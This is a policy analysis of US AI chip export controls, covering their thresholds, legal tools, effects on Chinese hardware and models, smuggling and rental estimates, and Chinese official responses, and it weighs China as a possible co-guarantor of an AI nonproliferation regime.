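# US chip export controls and China's role as co-leader of an AI nonproliferation regime

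## What would China be asked to guarantee, and what do US chip controls deny it?

In an AI nonproliferation regime, leading AI states would limit who else can obtain the most dangerous AI systems or the means to build them. The model is the nuclear regime, in which states without nuclear weapons agree under a 1968 treaty not to acquire them, and a group of supplier states coordinates limits on nuclear exports. No such regime exists for AI, but the United States has a large system of export controls on AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, and on the tools that make the chips. It began these controls in October 2022 and aimed them at China.

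US and Chinese companies lead the world in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, so anyone designing a regime has to decide what role China plays in it. Two detailed proposals from 2025 both depend on China's help, but to very different degrees. At most, China would be a co-guarantor, which means it would help write and enforce the limits as well as obey them.

### Two proposals and four tasks

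The more modest proposal is one chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security. It calls for states to keep AI chips, model weights (the trained parameters of a model) and dangerous AI abilities away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. China is not counted among them. Between great powers, the paper relies on deterrence, since each side would know that the other could sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

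*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) goes much further. It sets out a full draft treaty to stop anyone building AI far beyond human ability, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the US organisation behind the paper, regards as a likely cause of human extinction. The United States and China would be the first two members of the treaty's governing Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. Either government could also veto the technical body that runs the system from day to day. The paper states that the political will for such a treaty is missing.

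Together, the proposals would require a guarantor to restrain its own developers, withhold chips and weights from others, accept and help run inspections, and punish breaches.

The two proposals differ most on domestic restraint. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in training, and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so Beijing would have had to forbid it. They call these thresholds best guesses, because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues set no such cap. They want developers to verify customers' identities before unlocking hazardous abilities and to train models to refuse terrorists' requests. They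 also want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to treat advanced chips as governments treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and firmware would let a chip establish its own location and shut down if it was somewhere it shouldn't be. For model weights, they deliberately propose a weaker standard, protection against terrorists and insiders. They argue that security capable of defeating a superpower's spies would take years and would drive out the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, only parties could own AI chips or chip plants that might lead to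 superintelligence if left unsupervised, and the parties would deny both to everyone else.

Inspection is the most intrusive task. Under the draft treaty, each state would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. A training run between the two thresholds could begin only after inspectors from both the United States and China were physically present and had approved it in writing. This would apply to runs in any country, including the United States and France, so China would have to help staff a worldwide inspectorate as well as admit American inspectors to its own data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a less demanding arrangement, in which rivals would use the threat of sabotage to extract inspections from one another.

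Scher and colleagues would first punish violations with diplomacy and sanctions, but would also allow any other measure that would disrupt a forbidden project. Hendrycks and colleagues envisage fines, criminal charges and supply bans for smugglers. If a great power overreaches, they envisage cyberattacks on its data centres and, in the extreme case, physical strikes.

### Why China's consent matters

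If China stayed outside the regime, it could undo it in two ways. The first is by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. No government can recall the copies once they are out. DeepSeek released R1 and its predecessor V3 this way. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay that opposes the chip controls, concedes that some advanced Chinese models were released without the guardrails against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse that companies such as Anthropic prioritize.

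The other way is by supplying hardware. Huawei, the Chinese company, designs AI chips and builds large machines from them. Scher and colleagues list one of these machines, the CloudMatrix 384, among the clusters that inspectors would have to watch. American officials can threaten a foreign buyer of the machine, but they have little practical power over the factory that makes it.

Scher and colleagues also estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint US–Chinese halt with no enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next country caught up. Both estimates come from public comparisons of model performance and assume that followers would keep up their pace with no leader to imitate, which is doubtful. Even as a rough figure, six months is very little time to solve a safety problem that Scher and colleagues think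 may need decades.

The Cairo Review essay draws the strongest conclusion, that no globally acceptable set of guardrails is possible without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably not go that far, because a single state can take most of their measures at home. But they too want an agreement between states on open weights, and it would achieve little without China, a leading publisher of them.

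### What the controls cover

An AI chip multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the results to running totals, trillions of times a second, across thousands of small units working in parallel. Training and running a model consist mostly of these steps. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips next to the processor that supplies it with data fast enough to keep it busy. Without it, much of the processor's speed is wasted. Lithography machines are used earlier, in the factory, to print circuits on silicon wafers by projecting patterns of light. The finer the lines a machine can print, the more transistors fit on a chip.

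US officials rank chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a notice from the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second. The 2 is there because the industry usually counts one multiplication and one addition as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is often the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Including it allows a fair comparison between chips that process short numbers quickly and chips that process longer ones more slowly. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers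 scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at more than one bit length, officials use its highest score. They ignore the faster speeds that manufacturers quote for "sparse" data, where the chip skips zeros.

Take the H200, the Nvidia chip that was, in November 2026, the most advanced that China could buy under US licence. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a note from a data-centre contractor, gives its speed as 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. MacTOPS is half of that, 494.75, and so:

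2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

The strictest control begins at a TPP of 4,800, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that. Scher and colleagues calculate a TPP of 15,824 for the older H100, almost the same as the H200's, although the H200 has more and faster memory. TPP does not account for memory, which is one reason to treat it as a rough guide to a chip's value to an AI developer.

Two further measures fill some of the gaps. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and a chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the strictest control if its density reaches 5.92. This covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could wire together in large numbers. High-bandwidth memory is controlled if its data speed exceeds two gigabytes a second per square millimetre, but memory already packaged with a processor, as in a finished AI chip, is exempt. The memory control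 therefore burdens Chinese companies that want to build their own AI chips.

### The legal tools

US chip controls work through a licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the system's founding rule, requires a licence to send listed chips or chipmaking tools to China. Officials review most applications under a presumption of denial, but factories in China that belong to American or certain allied companies get case-by-case review when they apply for tools. The bureau expected the chip and computer controls to add about 1,600 applications a year. An exporter also needs a licence for an unlisted item if they know it is going to a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, and an American engineer needs one to service some foreign-made machines there. Officials can relax the requirement without repealing it, as the Bureau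 of Industry and Security (2026) did in January 2026 when it moved chips of the H200's class from presumed denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions.

The Entity List names organisations that US officials have reasonable cause to believe are involved in, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved in, activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, and it imposes extra licence requirements on exports to them. The 2022 rule tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including the National University of Defense Technology, seven national supercomputing centres, and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which organisations to list. It can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its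 terms, a difference that would matter to any government trying to negotiate its companies off the list.

The foreign direct product rule extends both tools to goods that never enter the United States. A chip made in Taiwan falls under US export law if the seller knows it is bound for China and either the chip or the essential equipment in the plant that made it is the direct product of specified American technology or software. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so controls that covered only exports from the United States would miss much of the trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a similar reason for applying the rule to the 28 listed organisations, saying that many supercomputer parts depend on American technology but are made elsewhere. The rule also requires a Chinese company that designs an advanced chip with American software to get a US licence before sending the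 design abroad for manufacture.

The bureau built up the system in three main steps.

- October 2022: the founding rule put advanced chips, computers containing them, and certain chipmaking tools under licence for China. It added the supercomputer and chip-factory controls and created two new foreign direct product rules, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers.
- October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the chip thresholds and widened the map. Sellers now needed licences for many more countries, including states in Central Asia and the Middle East, partly because Washington feared that chips would leak from there to China, as the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains. Applications for the added countries generally enjoyed a presumption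 of approval, but not where the buyer had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A companion rule revised the controls on chipmaking tools.
- December 2024: a third package brought high-bandwidth memory under control, listed more tools and added further foreign direct product rules. It also put Chinese companies from across the chip supply chain on the Entity List, an expansion that The Cairo Review essay calls massive.

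Two later measures applied the same tools to third countries. The first was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, since withdrawn. The second was a November 2026 rule on renting computing power abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises the second rule.

### Target and enforcer

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2022 that the controls were meant to hold back China's military modernisation, including its nuclear weapons development, and its surveillance of its own citizens. A year later it added that China wanted advanced AI models to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. Only a minor provision covers the actors that a nonproliferation regime would exist to stop, by putting the same chips under older anti-terrorism controls for Iran, Syria and North Korea. The Cairo Review essay argues that the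 chip controls and the nonproliferation project both grew out of researchers' proposals to restrict computing power so that nobody could misuse AI. Around 2021 and 2022, Washington narrowed that idea to restricting China.

China would therefore be a target of one supply regime and an enforcer of another, both covering the same goods. *Superintelligence Strategy* expresses the hope that if the United States treats AI chips like fissile material, China may come to do so too. Yet its worked example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that acquires chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China. The paper offers a way to reconcile these positions. Washington wanted Russia to keep close track of its uranium after the Soviet collapse because loose uranium endangered everyone, and it could want the same of China's chips without wanting China to have more of them. This is coherent, but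 Nunn–Lugar, the American programme the paper cites, gave Russia money and equipment, while China would be taking on similar duties under an embargo.

The draft treaty conflicts with the US aim of staying ahead in AI. As a party, China could own AI chips and chip plants under supervision, and the export bans would apply to states that stayed out. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US lead in AI as a drawback of their plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the need to maintain American technological superiority even as it eased restrictions on H200 sales in January 2026. Under the treaty, a US government would have to give up that aim or find a way to pursue it against its fellow guarantor.

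Each party would also have to submit a register of its large clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips in each and their serial numbers where available. Smugglers have brought American chips into China through third countries, on a large scale according to the Carnegie Endowment. This early step would put Beijing in the awkward position of giving a body that Washington helps oversee an inventory of the chips Chinese companies had obtained in breach of US law.

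## How far do the controls hold back Chinese AI?

The chip controls have held back China's hardware much more than its models. Chinese companies have between 5 and 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Huawei's output in 2026 will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Yet the best Chinese models are about three to eight months behind the best American ones. People who argue about the controls often cite one of these measures as if it were enough to determine the others.

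### The stock of computing power

In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Myth of the AI Race*, former Pentagon official Colin Kahl put US firms' share of the world's stock of AI computing power at roughly 70 percent and Chinese firms' at around 10 percent. He considers this gap a bigger American advantage than the lead in models.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Five American companies owned more than 70 percent, and Google alone owned about a quarter of the total. Epoch AI estimated these shares by converting chip sales into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power, and dividing them among buyers using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates.

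The count by location uses customs records, which work well because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. An October 2026 result in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* shows that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. The American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

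Smuggling explains most of the difference between the 5 and 10 percent counts of China's share. The April count by owner left out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added to its data later that month. Epoch estimates that they made up about 3 percent of the world total, which would bring China's share to roughly 8 percent. China's share in both counts excludes the American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

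### Yearly output

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026), Chris McGuire estimated that Chinese companies would produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms that year, not counting any finished chips China bought from abroad. McGuire is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council.

McGuire doesn't show how he calculated that number, but he published a similar calculation in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025. He multiplied the number of chips each company would make by the total processing performance of each chip. He assumed that Huawei would make a million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 6.75 million, which put Huawei's output at just under 3 percent of Nvidia's. Doubling his assumption for Huawei raised its share to only 4 or 5 percent. The Institute for Progress, a US think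 tank, put the figure at 1 to 2 percent of US production, an estimate David Feith cited in testimony published by the Hudson Institute.

The most detailed estimate is in Epoch AI's *Will Huawei Catch Up to Nvidia by 2030?*, updated in September 2026. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100s, Huawei's output would be a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's. This is higher than McGuire's figure partly because Epoch expects Huawei to make more chips. The percentage would be smaller if the American total included Google's and Amazon's chips, though a full Chinese total would also include designers such as Cambricon.

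Epoch built its estimate from Huawei's supplies of memory:

| Huawei chip | Estimated number, 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

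Only about a sixth of these chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up this stock in 2026. Huawei's main domestic supplier, CXMT, has only begun to make HBM in quantity. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

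More memory would not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Epoch estimates that by 2028 Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will have fallen from 73 times to 11 times, but its chips will have nine times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times. Together, these changes would shrink Nvidia's lead in total computing power from about 200 times to about 100 times. Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows because Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers could provide in 2028, it would produce only 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

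These forecasts depend on outside estimates of how fast CXMT will grow. Huawei also does better if output is measured by memory speed instead of arithmetic, reaching about 3 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028. Its software is a weakness, though. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still couldn't complete a training run. The forecasts would have to be very far off to change the conclusion, since the gap in domestically supported output stays above 20 times even at the extremes of Epoch's range.

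China's share of the chip stock is larger than its share of output because it has imported so many chips, legally and illegally, and further imports could quickly raise that share. According to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has about the same processing performance as an H100, so the stockpile has roughly two-thirds of the total processing performance of Huawei's output for the year.

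### The lag between models

The lag is the time since American models could first do what the best Chinese models can do now. McGuire puts it at eight months, again without giving a method. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) puts it at about three months in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it. In December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and its lag was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded at the time that Moonshot was already selling access to the model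 on 23 October. The lag on that date was 52 days, so the choice of date alone can nearly double the result.

The choice of test matters at least as much. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. Its *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months on cyber capability in October for GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that the previous version, released in June 2026, was about level overall with an American model from December 2025 and matched one from February on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

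Developers can also tune a model to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. That makes McGuire's figure of eight months more plausible than it looks beside Raschka's three. None of these comparisons include American companies' unreleased models, which also makes McGuire's figure more plausible. But most of the comparisons track open-weight models, and a Chinese company could also have a better model it hasn't released.

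The cyber figure is probably the most useful for a nonproliferation regime because it suggests how long it takes for a dangerous ability to become publicly available. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. If Chinese companies keep releasing weights, American developers' restrictions on an ability like this would give the rest of the world about half a year before it became public.

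### Smuggling, renting and distillation

Some of China's progress comes from American technology that reaches it despite the controls, and the best-studied route is smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The 90 percent confidence range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end, most of China's computing power would have been smuggled in.

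Epoch's researchers estimated the flow of smuggled chips to China from both ends. On the export side, they added up publicly alleged cases, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up most of that total. In the first, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. In the second, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The US Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

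The researchers then adjusted for undetected cases by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and got a median of 530,000. That detection rate is close to a guess, though studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced it. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the amount each one sells and got 700,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000. The rough agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch's black-market model both borrow from the same earlier study.

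Trade records provide separate evidence of possible chip smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

Remote access is harder to measure than smuggling and may be larger. US law generally allowed Chinese companies to rent American chips in data centres abroad until a rule targeted the practice in November 2026. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with chip sales and subtracts sales to China, sales to buyers that don't rent out computing power, and the chips set aside for leading American AI developers, which leaves about 11 million H100-equivalents. This is an upper limit on what Chinese companies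 could be renting, because customers from other countries use the same data centres. Even a tenth of it would be more than Epoch's median estimate for smuggling.

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers. This requires no chips from the competitor and costs much less than discovering the same abilities from scratch. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

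It is hard to say how many months of progress distillation accounts for, but Anthropic created something close to a natural experiment when it strengthened its defences in the summer of 2026. Chinese companies then released no major models for about two months, which critics took as proof that the companies depended on copying. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, answers that Kimi K3.1 Pro still arrived in October and cut the gap on one index from 12 points to 3. Moonshot attributes the previous model K3's jump to its own changes in architecture. This is reasonable evidence that Moonshot can improve without much fresh copying, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot used answers collected before the defences were strengthened.

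### Do better algorithms make the chips matter less?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls are designed as if chips were a permanent chokepoint, which they no longer are. Developers increasingly improve models by making algorithms more efficient, and a company short of chips has the strongest reason to do so. DeepSeek's high-performing model cost far less than its American competitors' models because of better memory management and synthetic data. A country may also benefit more from smaller, widely used models than from the single best model. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. It would add other controls, including limits on who can use powerful models through the cloud and what they can ask of them.

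Brookings, a US think tank, is even more sceptical about going further. It argues that extending the controls to more third countries would do little except isolate American companies from the world market.

Greater efficiency has not reduced demand for chips. McGuire notes that the computing power needed to train a frontier model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and that DeepSeek names access to computing power as its biggest constraint. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even American companies can't buy enough chips, according to the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). A better algorithm lets a follower match last year's models with fewer chips, but a rival with many more chips can use the same algorithm to build a better model.

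A rough calculation helps to weigh these arguments. US firms have about seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms. Suppose each side put the same share of it into its best model, and computing power alone decided how good that model was. With requirements growing 4.2 times a year, the Chinese side would be this far behind:

ln 7 ÷ ln 4.2 ≈ 1.36 years, or about 16 months

The measured lag is between a fifth and a half of that. So Chatham House is right that the chip shortage has set China back less than you would expect from the hardware figures. Better algorithms may explain the difference, but so may distillation, rented chips, or the large amount of computing power that American companies use to serve customers.

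The chip shortage may hurt China most in running models for users. A company can train one excellent model with a limited number of chips, but it needs many more to run that model for millions of people. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Lower prices probably explain some of this gap. A chip shortage would also reduce revenue, and its effect would not show up in benchmark scores.

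### Leverage and standing

The strength of the controls creates a dilemma for anyone who wants China as a co-guarantor. If the controls are tight, Washington has something valuable to trade, but China joins as the weaker party. McGuire, who thinks tighter controls could stretch China's lag to 18 or 24 months, accepts that China would then have little leverage in negotiations. China might well obey the limits, but it would have little say in writing them and few chips of its own to withhold from anyone.

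If the controls do little to hold back Chinese AI, China can negotiate more nearly as an equal, because its companies can release models almost as dangerous as the American ones. But a licence to buy chips is also worth less to Beijing, since Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them or manage with fewer. Judging by the 2026 figures, the controls severely limit China's hardware but only slightly hold back its models.

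## How does the Chinese government describe the controls?

The Chinese government describes the chip controls as an attempt to hold China back under the pretext of national security. It has made this complaint since 2023 in speeches, documents on global AI governance, and responses to new US rules. These statements are the best public evidence of the conditions under which Beijing would help limit other countries' access to AI.

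### From containment to AI governance

In March 2023, five months after the first controls, Xi Jinping told delegates at an annual political congress in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States had pursued "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China", according to Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2023). Chinese leaders don't usually criticise the United States so directly in public, according to the journal China Leadership Monitor. Xi did not mention chips in the remark, but The Manila Times' *Xi slams US-led 'suppression of China'* (2023) notes that Washington had recently tightened sanctions on Chinese chipmakers and that Beijing wanted strategic industries to depend less on imports.

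In October 2023, China included its complaint about the controls in its proposals for governing AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) a day after Washington tightened the chip rules. The commerce ministry condemned "unilateral bullying tactics" in response to the new rules, according to Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. The Initiative is more diplomatic and doesn't name the United States. It gives all countries "equal rights to develop and use AI", opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others, and objects to disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

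The Initiative also supports much of what a nonproliferation regime would need. It calls for joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and for AI that people can monitor, trace and keep under control. These aims are close to those of Hendrycks and colleagues. However, it also calls for AI technologies to be open source, which conflicts with their proposed ban on releasing the weights of dangerous models.

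The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is milder still. It calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" without mentioning export controls, and it supports the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". The word "non-sensitive" leaves room to withhold some technology, though the plan doesn't specify which.

In July 2025, on the day it published the plan, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A foreign ministry official said in Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government. Twenty-nine countries founded it a year later. One of its objectives is to increase access to AI technologies, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation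 Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a regional communications body. The plan calls the United Nations the "main channel" for its work on digital governance, but the new organization is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports.

At the conference that followed the signing, Xi (2026) presented opposition to this kind of security control as part of making AI safe. In a passage on AI safety in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi called for monitoring, emergency response and permanent human control of AI. In the same passage, he asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to oppose placing one country's security above that of others.

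### Five charges and their terms

Chinese officials commented on the controls twice in November 2026. On 12 November a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about a Chinese university that had reportedly bought several H200s despite the US rules. Mao did not know about the case but restated China's position (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026). On 17 November the foreign and commerce ministries both attacked the new US rule on remote access. The statements make five charges, and each suggests something about how China would want to enforce limits on others.

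All three statements accuse Washington of stretching the concept of national security too far, which implies that some security controls are legitimate. China has such controls itself. The government's November 2025 white paper on arms control describes Chinese export controls on biological items with both civilian and military uses. China also requires foreign buyers of its weapons to certify who will use them and for what. Beijing could therefore probably enforce limits on a short list of dangerous items if it had helped write the list. It would be harder to persuade Beijing to restrict general-purpose AI chips, as both of the 2025 proposals would, because almost every civilian use of AI needs them too.

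Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called the remote access rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). This is an objection to method, and China would presumably prefer penalties to come from a body in which it had a vote. On Iran's nuclear programme, the white paper supports negotiation and opposes both force and "illegal sanctions". The consensus-based treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would partly meet this preference, but the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues envisage would not.

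Guo also accused the United States of long-arm jurisdiction, or applying one country's law to companies in another. The new rule requires US licences for chip shipments to companies in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. If China held to this objection, it would expect each government to police its own companies or accept outside policing by treaty. That would be a serious problem for enforcement, because governments along the smuggling routes may have little reason to stop a profitable trade.

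A treaty could solve part of this problem, because China accepts foreign inspectors when it has agreed to them. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, including 508 at civilian industrial sites, and the white paper says no other member has received more. This is a useful precedent, though inspecting a chemical plant is probably less sensitive than letting American officials examine leading Chinese AI companies' data centres.

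Mao's complaint about "discriminatory lists" concerns measures such as the Entity List. It suggests that China would want rules based on what a buyer does, regardless of nationality. But China doesn't oppose every unequal rule. It defends the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises China and four other countries as nuclear-weapon states. The white paper alleges double standards in the US and British plan to supply Australia with submarine reactors and weapons-grade uranium.

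As a co-guarantor of an AI regime, China would again be on the privileged side of an unequal rule. It would have to deny other countries things it kept for itself, after promising them equal rights to develop AI. Some of those countries, including Indonesia and Brazil, have joined its new organisation. This inequality is probably the biggest conflict between China's stated principles and the role of co-guarantor, and lifting the US controls would not resolve it.

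Finally, Beijing accuses Washington of breaking its word. Guo said that the rule went against the "common understandings" between the two sides, and the commerce ministry cited the consensus between the two presidents, but neither identified a specific promise. In August, the ministry had similarly objected that the US telecoms regulator had kept restricting Chinese companies since the leaders' 2025 meeting in Busan (China Daily, *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs*, 2026). Beijing seems to think that a deal between presidents should stop every US agency from adding restrictions. Washington may not think it has promised anything so broad, so any deal involving the chip controls would need to make the scope of any promise explicit.

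### Two ministries and the scholars

On 17 November the two ministries made the same basic complaint but proposed different responses. Guo accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries and promised "necessary steps". The commerce ministry focused on market rules and the trade order. It asked the United States to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures if the United States refused (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The commerce ministry's threat is more concrete because the ministry also runs China's export controls.

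The shared complaint probably comes from China's top leadership. In its Chinese text, carried in National Business Daily's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry accuses Washington of 泛化国家安全概念, literally "generalising the concept of national security". Xi used the same phrase in July. Neither ministry mentioned AI safety or the danger of misuse in its remarks on 17 November, even though the US rule concerned access to the most powerful AI chips.

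Chinese scholars quoted in the press mostly support the official position, but with different emphasis. One analyst said that Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional" for China, according to a March 2026 headline in Global Times. That is hard to reconcile with the foreign ministry's claim that the controls suppress China's high-tech industries. But it helps Beijing in negotiations, because China has less reason to make concessions for chips it can do without.

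An arms-control scholar comes closest to discussing a shared regime, in a commentary that Pan-African News Wire (2025) republished. The scholar writes that China wants to balance nonproliferation duties with a right to peaceful uses of technology, and that it has secured three UN General Assembly resolutions on the subject. Applied to AI, that principle would require a regime both to give countries access to civilian technology and to deny them dangerous systems. These commentators stay close to official policy, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese experts think in private.

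### China's own export controls

China has its own export controls, and the best known cover rare earths, a group of 17 metals. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. Since April 2025, exporters have needed case-by-case licences for seven of these metals, including two that are critical for the strong magnets in electric vehicles and missiles. In October 2025, Beijing added five more metals, along with some processing equipment and battery materials.

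The October rules also covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. China's rare-earth controls had not done this before, though the United States had long applied similar rules to semiconductors, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out.

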